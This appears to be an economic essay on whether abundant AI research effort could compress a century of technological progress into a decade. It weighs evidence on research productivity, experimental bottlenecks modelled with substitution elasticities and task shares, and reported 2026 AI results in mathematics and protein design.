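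The lasting damage came from losing things the scientists had made themselves, such as instruments, specimens and specially bred organisms. In 2002 a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz destroyed genetic strains that had taken one scientist 14 years to develop. Scientists who lost only equipment they could buy again had at most two bad years. Waldinger's bombed departments fit this pattern if most of what they lost was replaceable, although a department, unlike a single scientist, can also recover by hiring new people.

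Heads of older laboratories often recovered from losing even specialised equipment by changing topic. Baruffaldi and Gaessler infer that old equipment had kept them on lines of research that were running out. They acknowledge that having more money and collaborators may also have helped these scientists.

### Population and technology over a million years

The largest-scale evidence covers most of human history. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, started from the same fact as Romer, that everyone can use the same idea at once. If each person has some small chance of thinking of something useful, a population twice as large will have twice as many ideas, and its technology will grow twice as fast. Kremer also assumed that, before modern times, technology determined how many people the land could feed. In this model, better technology increased the population, which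 in turn improved technology further.

In this model, the population's growth rate is proportional to its size. Kremer found that this prediction fits most of history, but it no longer holds. The world's population has more than doubled since the 1960s, yet its growth rate has fallen because people in richer countries have fewer children.

Even the earlier record doesn't prove that more people cause better technology. Good technology feeds more people, so the two would go together even if extra people never invented anything. Kremer therefore looked for societies that had started with different populations and then lost contact with one another. When the last ice age ended about 12,000 years ago, rising seas separated several parts of the world. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes his ranking of their technology in about 1500. The Old World, which had the most land, had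 the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with cities and elaborate calendars, followed by mainland Australia and then Tasmania, whose people lacked even boomerangs and bone needles. Collins's *More people, more ideas* quotes a passage in which Kremer adds tiny Flinders Island, where the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

If size made no difference, five regions would fall into exactly this order by luck only once in 120 times. The main rival explanation is that a larger landmass also has a greater variety of climates and more species that people can farm, so its inhabitants might have advanced faster even if population had no effect on invention. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of population from the effects of climate and species.

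Discover's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* describes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's explanation for the loss of complex skills in Tasmania. The first Tasmanians were skilled toolmakers, but after the sea rose, the island's roughly 4,000 people were too few to pass on complex skills. On this account, a large population is valuable because people can copy skills from many others, and the number of inventors matters less. Kremer's evidence therefore supports the claim that more people produce more technology, but it can't show that they do so by thinking, because a larger population also has more farmers trying out seeds and more traders carrying tools from place to place.

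### More research for the same growth

For the modern period, economists can measure research effort as well as population. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) made the best-known attempt, and their estimate of β appears in MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation. Their most striking figures are for computer chips. Clancy reports in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* that the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, while the research effort behind each doubling has grown nearly twentyfold. Each unit of effort therefore produces about a twentieth of the percentage improvement it once did.

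Bloom and colleagues measured effort by dividing research spending by a scientist's wage, which gives the number of scientists that firms could have hired with the whole budget. Since firms also spend that money on instruments and materials, the twentyfold rise includes more experimental equipment as well as more thinking. Bloom and colleagues found the same general pattern in crop yields, medicine, company performance and the TFP of the whole US economy.

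Jones's model predicts these results, but they are also consistent with the view that research has little to do with the pace of progress. Suppose that technology grew by 1.25% a year entirely because factories learned from experience, and that firms hired 4% more researchers each year to no effect. Progress per researcher would still halve about every 18 years, because the same growth would be divided by a rising number of researchers.

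The chip trend can also be read another way. The industry long planned its products around a doubling every two years, and firms may have hired as many engineers as they needed to keep to that schedule. The engineers would still have been essential, but the planned pace would have determined the amount of research. Steady trends alone can't show which reading is right, so economists need cases like the Nazi dismissals, in which the number of researchers changed for reasons unrelated to the pace of progress.

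Most of the recent dispute concerns what counts as a constant rate of progress. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. That increase was 1.5% of the 1980 yield of about 100 bushels, but would be only 1% of a yield of 150. Bloom and colleagues would say that the same research effort was achieving less. Their critics reply that it was adding as many bushels per acre each year as before.

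Other critics object to following one technology at a time. Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel argued in 2021 that progress comes mostly from new kinds of technology, such as cars, so the growing difficulty of breeding faster horses is a poor measure of it. Bloom and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They measured medical progress in years of life saved, which should reflect new types of treatment as well as improvements to old ones, and found that each year saved takes more and more research. Firms also need more research to raise their sales by a given percentage, even though they can invent whatever they like. But company sales and TFP both depend on much besides research. The economist Dietrich Vollrath attributes much of the slowdown in US TFP growth since 2000 to causes such as people spending more on services.

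Evidence from science mostly points the same way. Until the 1970s, nearly 90% of science Nobel prizes went to discoveries from the previous 20 years, but the share is now about half. Staša Milojević, who studies scientific publishing, counts the distinct phrases in equal-sized samples of paper titles to see how many topics scientists are working on. The number of distinct phrases grew for most of the twentieth century but has fallen since 2005. Neither measure counts ideas directly, and the Nobel figures could partly reflect a longer queue of deserving candidates.

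Clancy finds wide agreement that steady percentage growth has required more and more research, but much less agreement about why. Discoveries may get harder to make as the easy ones run out. Or the institutions of science may have got worse, for example because companies have withdrawn from basic research or because scientists chase citations. If the remaining problems are harder, AI researchers will face the same difficulty as human ones. But a laboratory of AI researchers might avoid some of the difficulty if bad incentives are to blame, in which case the estimate of β from the human record would be too pessimistic.

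### Research's share of productivity growth

Another approach is to estimate how much of past growth came from research. In their Epoch AI article, Erdil and Barnett estimate that research accounted for half of TFP growth and a fifth of labour productivity growth. Of the 0.8 percentage points a year of TFP growth, they attribute 0.2 to private research, using a figure from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They attribute another 0.2 to public research, based on a 2023 estimate by the economists Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens that it accounts for about a quarter of TFP growth on average. Labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year, and about half of that came from capital deepening, which means that workers had more equipment to work with.

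The total of 0.4 points for all research is approximate, because the average share used for public research may not fit this period and the private contribution is rounded. If the private contribution were 0.15 or 0.25 points instead of 0.2, research would account for 44% or 56% of TFP growth.

Erdil and Barnett support the estimate by comparing spending. The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private research. This five-to-one ratio matches their estimates that capital deepening provides half of labour productivity growth and private research a tenth. But they also say that most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the firm that pays for it. Firms have no reason to count those benefits when they set their budgets, so research should contribute more to growth than its share of spending suggests. Erdil and Barnett mention this objection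 but doubt that the effect is large enough to make research the source of most TFP growth.

The benefits of research can cross borders as well as pass between firms. American companies use ideas from foreign laboratories, but an estimate based on American research spending leaves out the work that produced those ideas. The émigré chemists brought foreign knowledge with them. In mathematics, Borjas and Doran found that after 1990 the share of American citations going to older Soviet papers was 40% higher than the earlier trend implied, although many of those papers had been available in translation for years. The official figures also miss improvements by workers and engineers that nobody records as research.

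The most important reply is that capital deepening itself depends on new technology. If technology stood still, each additional machine per worker would add less than the one before, and firms would eventually stop adding them. In the standard model, capital and output eventually grow at the same rate, which gives

long-run growth of labour productivity = growth of TFP ÷ (1 − capital's share of income).

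If capital's share of income is one third, the 0.4 percentage points of TFP growth from research would support 0.6 points of labour productivity growth. This would raise research's share of the total from about a fifth to just under a third.

Erdil and Barnett answer that TFP varies between countries and periods for many reasons other than research. This is a strong argument about gaps between countries, since firms in India and the United States can read the same scientific papers. It is weaker for growth in the most advanced economies. Better management can help a country catch up, but it is harder to see how management could keep doubling productivity in the leading economies without new technology.

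They also point out that, even if research caused all TFP growth, the estimates by Bloom and colleagues imply that 10% more research spending would eventually raise output by only about 3%. Increasing labour by 10% would raise output by about 6%. This is a good reason to accept their main thesis, that ordinary work will be a valuable use for AI. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to increase research effort by far more than 10%.

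MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast can hold even if research played a much smaller role in past growth. Suppose that research produced only half of the normal 1.25% yearly growth in TFP. Research effort still grew by 4% a year, so ideas must have got harder to find twice as quickly as they assume, which raises β from 2.4 to 4.8. If research effort then grows ten-million-fold in a decade, as in their conservative scenario, TFP rises about 6-fold instead of 33-fold. That is still about 145 years' worth of normal progress. If research produced only a quarter of past growth, the decade would bring nearly 80 years' worth. Both figures assume that the new researchers would get as much laboratory equipment and experimental time for each unit of effort as researchers had in the past.

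## Experiment as a separate input to research

If AI researchers get less laboratory time than human researchers have had, their results will depend on how far extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. An experiment here means any act that obtains information that reasoning from present knowledge could not supply. Examples include running a clinical trial, pointing a telescope at a new patch of sky, driving a prototype until it breaks, and putting a product on sale to see who buys it.

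The line between experiment and reasoning shifts as knowledge grows. Chemists can now calculate properties of many small molecules that earlier chemists had to measure. Training a trial version of an AI model is a borderline case. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, points out that the computer only does arithmetic, so unlimited thinkers could in principle work out the result in their heads. In practice nobody could, so AI researchers have to run the training and wait for the result, as biologists do with their experiments.

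Experiments take equipment, labor and waiting time. With more money, researchers can buy more microscopes and hire more technicians, although both take a while to arrive. They can also shorten some waits. A vaccine trial with twice as many volunteers reaches the required number of infections in about half the time. But finding out whether a vaccine still protects people after five years takes at least five years, whatever the budget.

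Such waits limit how fast a project can go even if the thinking takes no time. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If faster thinking can shorten only a share p of a job's time, the job can go at most 1 ÷ (1 − p) times as fast. A ten-year project with six years of thinking and four of waiting can therefore go at most 2.5 times as fast. Liang applies the rule mainly to work that needs human judgement, and notes that laboratory work and clinical trials add a separate delay.

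Amdahl's law concerns the length of one project, though, and a field can run many projects at once. A hundred trials run side by side take no longer than one. Waiting for results slows a whole field mainly when each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

### Thinkism and the returns to intelligence

The technology writer Kevin Kelly called the neglect of experiments "thinkism" in a 2008 essay of that name on his blog, The Technium. He was answering people who expected a superhuman AI to transform science within days of its arrival. In one scenario he quotes, the AI solves protein folding in a few hours, orders some proteins by email and has a working nanomachine by the end of the week.

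Kelly replied that this confuses intelligence with work. Nobody can discover how cells age by reading every paper and thinking about them, because the papers don't contain enough of the right data. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, however quickly the experimenter thinks.

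This is a good argument against a transformation in a week, but a much weaker one against a century of progress in a decade. If a round of mouse experiments takes three months, a decade is long enough for 40 rounds in a row, with many other experiments running alongside them. Kelly expected AI to speed up discovery, and hoped the speedup would be significant.

The claim about physicists is also too strong. They might find something new in the records of old collisions, or see a consequence of existing theories that everyone had missed. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that Einstein reached general relativity through mathematics, thought experiments and years of concentration, not just by gathering data. Astronomers still had to measure the bending of starlight before most physicists accepted the theory.

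Amodei's idea of marginal returns to intelligence turns the dispute into a question of degree. An air force with no spare planes gains little from more pilots, and a field with no spare data may gain little from more intelligence. He lists five things that could limit those returns:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and hardware run at their own pace, and many experiments have to build on earlier ones.
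- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- **Constraints from people.** Laws, habits and governments rule out some experiments and slow down others.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

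Experiments are how researchers get around the second limit, and the first limit determines how long those experiments take. Amodei expects most of the limits to loosen. For example, AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from live animals, or speed up the construction of a bigger particle accelerator. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, thinks even this is too cautious. AI would put more intellectual work into these bottlenecks than civilisation has put into any topic so far, so the commenter doubts that anyone can be confident there is no way around them. This is a good reason not to be certain, but it doesn't show that a way around them exists.

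Amodei forecasts that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. A tiny number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests to him that skill matters more than long searches. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

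He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. The average pace would be no faster in the second case, but one year is too short for experiments that have to be done in sequence, however many run in parallel.

Equipment could also explain the evidence about skill. Scientists who make several big discoveries often have instruments they built themselves and the best-equipped laboratories, and Baruffaldi and Gaessler found that losing such equipment does lasting damage to research. Many of the discoveries on Amodei's list are tools for experiments. Better thinkers might invent microscopes and gene editors much faster, but biologists would still have to use them on living cells to learn anything about disease.

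### A ceiling on the speed-up

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with a formula called constant elasticity of substitution. Forethought applies it to AI research, but it works for any field that needs both thinking and experiments. With equal weights on the two,

pace of progress = [½ × T^ρ + ½ × E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- T is the amount of thinking and E the amount of experiment, both set to 1 today.
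- ρ (rho) shows how easily one replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), so it is below 1 whenever ρ is negative.

Suppose that experiments stay at 1 while thinking grows without limit. If ρ is negative, T^ρ gets smaller as T grows and eventually vanishes. Only the experiments' half of the bracket is left, and the pace of progress can't rise above

ceiling = (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ).

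An elasticity of 0.83 corresponds to a ρ of −0.2, which gives a ceiling of 2^5, or 32 times today's pace. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.43 and a ceiling of about 5 times. A small difference in elasticity has a large effect, as these speed-ups with a fixed amount of experiment show:

| Elasticity | 1,000 times the thinking | 10 million times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
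|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 26 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 170 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 32 | 3,200 | no ceiling |

Even a ceiling of 32 might not allow a century of progress in a decade. Suppose that unlimited thinking raised effective research effort in MacAskill and Moorhouse's idea production function 32-fold on the first day of the decade, and that experiments then stayed fixed. Allowing for duplicated work, progress would start at more than 13 times its normal pace but slow to less than 3 times by the end as ideas got harder to find. The decade would yield roughly 54 years of normal progress, or roughly 23 with a ceiling of 5.

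These results depend on the equal weights as well as the elasticity. If experiments get a weight of only 0.3, the weight MacAskill and Moorhouse give to all physical inputs, the two ceilings rise to about 410 and 17. The decade then brings about 110 or 40 years' worth of progress.

The elasticities come from a very different setting. Erdil and Barnett took 0.7 from an estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Forethought reports that economists' estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. In the underlying studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically changed by a factor of about two, whereas the AI forecasts involve factors of millions. The studies also measured the effect of adding more workers, but AI could supply smarter ones.

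Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, possibly because firms eventually find methods that suit the inputs they have. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* makes the related objection that the formula describes what a given amount of thinking and experiment yields in one period, and leaves out ideas that later make the same experiments more productive. A field could therefore stay below the ceiling every year while the ceiling kept rising.

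But the factory estimates could also be too high for some kinds of research. A manager who is short of machines can often get more out of them by adding workers and shifts, but adding analysts can't shorten the wait to learn how many patients survive for five years. For AI research, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, reaches opposite conclusions depending on how it measures experiments.

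### Research as a list of tasks

The formula has only two inputs, thinking and experiment. Benjamin Jones divides research into a long list of tasks that people or machines can do, where machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. His model has three factors: the share of tasks that machines do, γ (gamma); how productive machines are at those tasks, compared with their cost; and the strength of bottlenecks, θ (theta), which plays the same role as ρ in the two-input formula.

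When θ is −1, progress depends on the harmonic average of what researchers get done at each task, which stays close to the lowest values. As θ falls further, progress depends increasingly on the weakest task and, in the limit, on that task alone.

Suppose people do every task in a field, and then machines take over a share γ of them at no cost and with unlimited output. Benjamin Jones's model gives

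speed-up = [1 ÷ (1 − γ)]^((θ − 1)/θ).

If machines take over half of the tasks, progress becomes four times as fast when θ is −1, but only twice as fast under the strictest bottleneck. If they take over nine tenths, progress becomes 100 times as fast in the first case and 10 times as fast in the second.

Much of this gain comes from reallocating the budget. Once half of the tasks cost nothing, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the other half and get twice as much of each done. The rest comes from having unlimited amounts of the free tasks. When θ is −1, this doubles progress again, for a fourfold increase in total. In the strictest case, it adds nothing, because the remaining human tasks still limit progress.

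| Case | Half of tasks free, budget moves | Half free, budget can't move | Nine tenths free, budget moves | Nine tenths free, budget can't move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = −1 | 4 times | 2 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| Strictest bottleneck | 2 times | no gain | 10 times | no gain |

A research director can spend the savings on technicians and equipment, but can't use them to make cells divide sooner. If the remaining tasks consist of waiting, the columns in which money doesn't move between tasks are the better guide. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, Jones (2026) gives an example in which researchers become infinitely productive at half of the tasks in cancer research and no more productive at the rest. Their overall productivity, measured as a harmonic average, only doubles. He expects experimentation to be the bottleneck once AI supplies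 plenty of ideas.

In Benjamin Jones's model, how many research tasks AI can do usually matters more than how well it does them. Equipment, materials and other non-labour inputs account for about a third of research spending. If θ is −1 and all of these inputs became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of the tasks these inputs do now, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

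Progress speeds up much more when AI takes over work that people do now than when it gets better at tasks machines already do. If machines already do half of all tasks, a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over roughly half of the remaining human ones, however capable it is. Even if machines were infinitely productive at every task they do, the maximum speed-up would be fourfold if AI took over a quarter of the human tasks and 225-fold if it took over 90%. A data centre full of genius-level AIs would transform pure mathematics, where nearly every task is thinking, but it might speed up drug development or particle physics only modestly.

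All of these numbers depend on θ. Benjamin Jones relies on a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found values below zero in every field, with a median of about −1. But they looked at how researchers of differing ability combine in teams, so the estimate may not hold for how thinking combines with experiments, or machines with people.

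He also argues that better tools have not sped up research in proportion. Statistical software does in a minute what would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy does not seem to have grown nearly that much faster. Telescopes and microscopes improved enormously on the naked eye without causing explosive progress in astronomy or biology. Erdil and Barnett make a similar point about decades of labour-saving programming tools.

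These examples are good evidence that greatly improving one task doesn't transform a field. They are weaker evidence of how strong the bottlenecks are, because nobody knows how fast economics would have advanced without computers. If the remaining questions were getting harder, the software could have raised productivity a great deal while only keeping progress going. Jones admits that it is hard to say how progress in economics should be measured.

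### Which tasks are thinking?

The share of tasks that AI could do is easier to study than θ, at least in principle. Erdil and Barnett attempted this with a list of 14 tasks for medical scientists, 6 of which they judged to need reasoning alone. With θ at −1, if AI did those 6 at no cost, research would go about 3 times as fast if the budget could move to the other tasks, and 1.75 times as fast if it couldn't.

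Their labels are guesses, though, and a "no" can reflect several different obstacles. Only three of the eight tasks labelled "no" are clearly manual: handling toxic materials safely, preparing tissue samples and operating equipment such as electron microscopes. Another is planning and directing studies, and the other four, such as investigating the causes of diseases, mix thinking with laboratory work.

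If AI did everything except the three manual tasks, the same formula would give a speed-up of about 22 times with a movable budget and nearly 5 times without one. These estimates are too high, because the mixed tasks are also partly manual. Still, the estimated speed-up can go from threefold to 22-fold depending on how one reads the same list.

Erdil and Barnett also had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into three groups: those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need skilled computer use, and those that need physical presence. They concluded that much of research involves physical work and the ability to manage long projects. The three groups distinguish physical requirements from other obstacles better than a yes-or-no classification does. But the model judged short job descriptions, and nobody checked its labels by watching researchers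 work.

Any such list also counts writing a grant application and preparing a tissue sample as one task each, although the first might take a week a year and the second most of every day. It describes research as people organise it now, but a laboratory with unlimited analysts and few technicians might choose different experiments.

### Getting more from each experiment

One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's replies to the problem of slow experiments is that fields that hardly need experiments could raise the average while others stall. In their conservative scenario, thinking alone would bring about 280 years' worth of progress in a decade. If some fields advanced this fast and the rest continued at their normal pace, the fast fields would have to account for at least a third of normal progress for the average to reach a century's worth in that decade. Whether mathematics, computer science, theoretical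 economics and computational biology account for a third depends on how much a theorem counts relative to a drug, and MacAskill and Moorhouse give no weights.

Their reply about experimental design is stronger. If experiments were the scarce input, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on choosing the most useful ones and analysing the results. A simple search shows how many experiments this could save. Suppose a chemist has 1,024 compounds and knows that exactly one of them kills a certain bacterium. Testing them one at a time could take 1,023 tests. But if the chemist numbers the compounds in ten-digit binary and, for each digit, tests a mixture of all the compounds with a 1 in that place, ten tests are enough, because each result gives one digit of the active compound's number.

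The chemist can also test all ten mixtures at once, so better design saves waiting time as well as materials. But no design can work with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests, because nine can distinguish only 512 possibilities. The method also assumes that the compounds don't interfere with one another, and the chemist may have to check that by experiment. Thinking can greatly reduce the number of experiments in a badly designed search, but it helps less where researchers already design their experiments well.

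Better ideas can also make experiments smaller. Amodei attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that barely work. The average new cancer drug adds only a few months of life, so doctors need large trials to distinguish its effect from chance. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug twice as effective needs about a quarter as many. If AI designed much better drugs, the same hospitals could test more of them, though doctors would still have to wait for late side effects.

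MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect researchers to learn more from old data and to replace many experiments with simulations, in fields such as biochemistry, materials science and robotics. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an encouraging example. It learned from structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, and has since predicted more than 200 million others. But Benjamin Jones notes that finding a protein's shape is only one step in designing a drug, and many of the others need experiments.

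No analysis of existing data can distinguish between two theories that predict the same results for every experiment done so far. Simulations also can't reveal a biological mechanism that is missing from both the model and the data, and they work best where scientists know the governing laws and have enough computing power. In chaotic systems, small errors in the starting measurements grow so quickly that even much more computation barely extends how far ahead anyone can predict.

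Kelly anticipated the argument that simulation could replace slow experiments. Researchers can run a model of a cell as fast as they like, he argued, but they still have to test it against real cells, which live at their own speed. A new model does need testing, but researchers can do some of it with results they already have. For example, they can check whether a simulated liver flags drugs that failed in past trials because they were poisonous. They would need new trials mainly for drugs that work in unfamiliar ways.

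The problem is hardest for treatments against ageing, whose effects on lifespan could take decades to appear. Amodei suggests that the most important advance might be a reliable biomarker, a sign in the body that shows early whether a treatment is slowing ageing. AI could look for candidates by comparing decades-old blood samples from long-running health studies with records of how long the donors lived. But a sign that predicts long life in untreated people might not do so in people who take a new drug, and finding that out would take a trial.

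## What AI has done for mathematics and for laboratory science

If abundant thinking can transform any field, it should transform mathematics first, and in 2026 AI gave mathematicians a great deal of it. Biologists had AI models of the same generation, but they still had to test the models' ideas in the laboratory.

### Old problems, quickly solved

The most famous result of the year concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. A formula called the zeta function equals zero at infinitely many points, and the hypothesis is that all the important ones lie on a single line. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that until last autumn nobody could rule out important zeros in more than a sliver of the strip around that line. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ruled them out in a quarter of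 the strip. The proof implies that the number of primes below 10^16 differs from the predicted number by at most roughly 10^14.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the whole hypothesis, which brings that figure down to roughly 10^8. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, which he said "far outpaced me near the finish line" (Golden 2026, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*).

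Four days later OpenAI settled how much work it takes to multiply two matrices (tables of numbers). With the method taught in schools, doubling the number of rows and columns multiplies the work by eight, or 2^3, so the exponent is 3. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that mathematicians had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024. In October an AI-generated proof lowered it to 9/4, a drop fifty times as large as the 0.0024 that people had achieved since 2010. With this exponent, doubling the rows and columns multiplies the work by about 4.8. Several outside researchers then proved the result again in their own ways. The November proof shows that no method can do better, although many experts had expected the answer to be 2.

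These successes appear to be part of a broad rise in the rate at which open problems are resolved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked which had been resolved. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year brought four. The recent annual rate is 16 times that of the best earlier year and more than 60 times the earlier average. Counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs that something always holds, made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

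The count measures how fast old questions get answered, but leaves out other parts of mathematics, such as new theories and new questions. The list is also finite, and at this pace it would run out in little more than a year. Separate problems are the easiest case for a large number of AI researchers, because nobody has to divide up the work or combine the results, the tasks Trammell expects to be difficult.

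### What the thinking cost

The zeta result was part of a release of 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a typical solution used $100 to $1,000 of computing. When OpenAI announced ten earlier solutions in the summer, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that it hadn't said how many problems it had failed to solve. This time we know that OpenAI set its model about 4,000 problems and that the model solved about 9% of them. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total cost per solved problem was between about $1,100 and $11,000. The upper figure is around a month's pay for an American mathematics professor.

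The hardest problems take more computing. OpenAI didn't find the zeta result by its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it used far more computing. Even so, the results go a long way towards settling one doubt about MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast, by showing that AI can replace human research thinking in mathematics, including some of the best of it.

Human understanding has not kept up with the proofs. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told Golden that he trusts the computer's check of the Riemann proof but doesn't yet understand the proof. Rubinstein (2026) wrote a 265-page guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems, but the draft of 22 November still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. After the October release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in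 *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. Borjas and Doran had mentioned that readers' limited attention could hold mathematics back, and it now looks like the scarcest input.

### Mathematics also has cheap tests

Mathematics has abundant testing as well as abundant thought, and the results of 2026 depended on both. They therefore don't show that thinking was the bottleneck all along.

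Alpöge released his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that checking a significant proof usually takes months; this one took a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, reports that dozens of people compiled the code and that several independent programs accepted the proof. People were still needed to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, but they had done that before the proof existed.

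Quick checking helps AI in mathematics at two stages. During training, a computer can mark millions of practice proofs and reward the correct ones. Later, when the AI is working on a problem, it can try thousands of arguments and discard those that fail. An AI for biology can't train this way on questions that take three months of cell culture to answer. Some of AI's ability in mathematics therefore comes from quick checking, so bench work alone doesn't explain the gap between the two fields.

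Mistakes get through when no computer has checked the argument. Only 42% of the October solutions came with a complete Lean proof. Within days OpenAI withdrew three papers and repaired 14 others. Maier reports that the three withdrawn papers had not been formalised and that the fault was a sign error.

Software security provides similar evidence. An attacker can easily test an idea by running the program and seeing whether it breaks. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, reports that people disclosed 39 security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 6 in all of 2025. AI found at least 18 of the 39.

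But the same survey has evidence that easy testing isn't enough to make progress accelerate. Anyone can test a change to the chess program Stockfish by having it play thousands of games, yet by August the program was improving no faster than before. Contests to compress a file or solve scheduling problems faster showed no acceleration either. This may not last, since the survey also listed the matrix exponent among the measures with no sign of acceleration, and AI lowered it two months later.

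### Is a theorem technological progress?

A theorem is new knowledge, so it counts as progress in MacAskill and Moorhouse's broad sense. But it adds to what people can make or do only if somebody finds a use for it, and so far hardly anyone has found a use for these theorems.

In Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026), the cryptographer Sophie Schmieg says the Riemann proof means "nothing at all" for cryptography. Results about the zeta function guarantee that certain tests for prime numbers work without relying on chance, but the versions that use chance are already fast, and their users can make the risk of error as small as they like. Maier thinks the matrix result won't change practical computing. An exponent describes how the work grows as tables become enormous, and a method with a low exponent can have so much fixed overhead that no real table is big enough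 for it to be faster.

Aaronson's example is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that phones and medical scanners do constantly. The old method takes a number of steps proportional to n × log n, and AI found one proportional to n × (log n)^0.9999999999999. Even for a trillion data points, the new method would save less than a trillionth of the work, assuming it had no extra overhead. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. He still expects some uses once people understand the new ideas, because mathematics has usually become useful this way.

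It has often taken a long time to do so:

| Mathematics | Use | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Euler's theorem on remainders, 1763 | RSA encryption, 1977 | 214 years |
| Radon's method for rebuilding an object from its projections, 1917 | First CT scan of a patient, 1971 | 54 years |
| Reed and Solomon's error-correcting codes, 1960 | Compact disc, 1982 | 22 years |
| Compressed sensing, 2006 | US clearance of faster MRI scans, 2017 | 11 years |

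The table lists only successes, and many theorems never find a use. The delays seem to be shrinking partly because a recent theorem that will take a century to find a use can't be in the table yet. A broader study, *The Dual Frontier* (2017) by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, followed chains of citations between scientific papers and patents. Those that were connected were typically two to four links apart, and mathematics was among the fields furthest from patents.

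More thinking could shorten some of these delays. Allan Cormack, who shared the Nobel prize for the CT scanner, worked out the mathematics himself because he didn't know of Radon's 1917 paper. An AI system trained on the mathematical literature might have found it for him in a minute. But the scanner also needed computers and X-ray detectors that nobody had in 1917, and the public had no use for encryption before computer networks existed.

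A mathematical result can also be useful immediately. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its AI had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. The work used about $100,000 of computing, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. People could benefit from the result without building anything, simply by not adopting a weak standard.

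Mathematics is a weak basis for MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument that fast fields could make up for slow ones. In 2026 the answers to famous problems came more than ten times as fast as usual, but the effect on what people can produce was too small to notice. The effect may look larger in twenty years.

### What biologists still had to do

The mathematician Antonio Auffinger has spent much of the past decade talking with biologists, and he writes in *Open problems, open mathematics* (2026) that their intuition for setting up an experiment feels like witchcraft to him. AI has become good at suggesting what to test, but people and robots still have to carry out the tests.

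On 24 November 2026, the day of the matrix proof, OpenAI published *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. OpenAI's general-purpose models had designed proteins to attach to five chosen targets, a common first step towards a drug. Specialised programs helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. A laboratory then had to make the proteins and measure whether they attached, and about 11% did.

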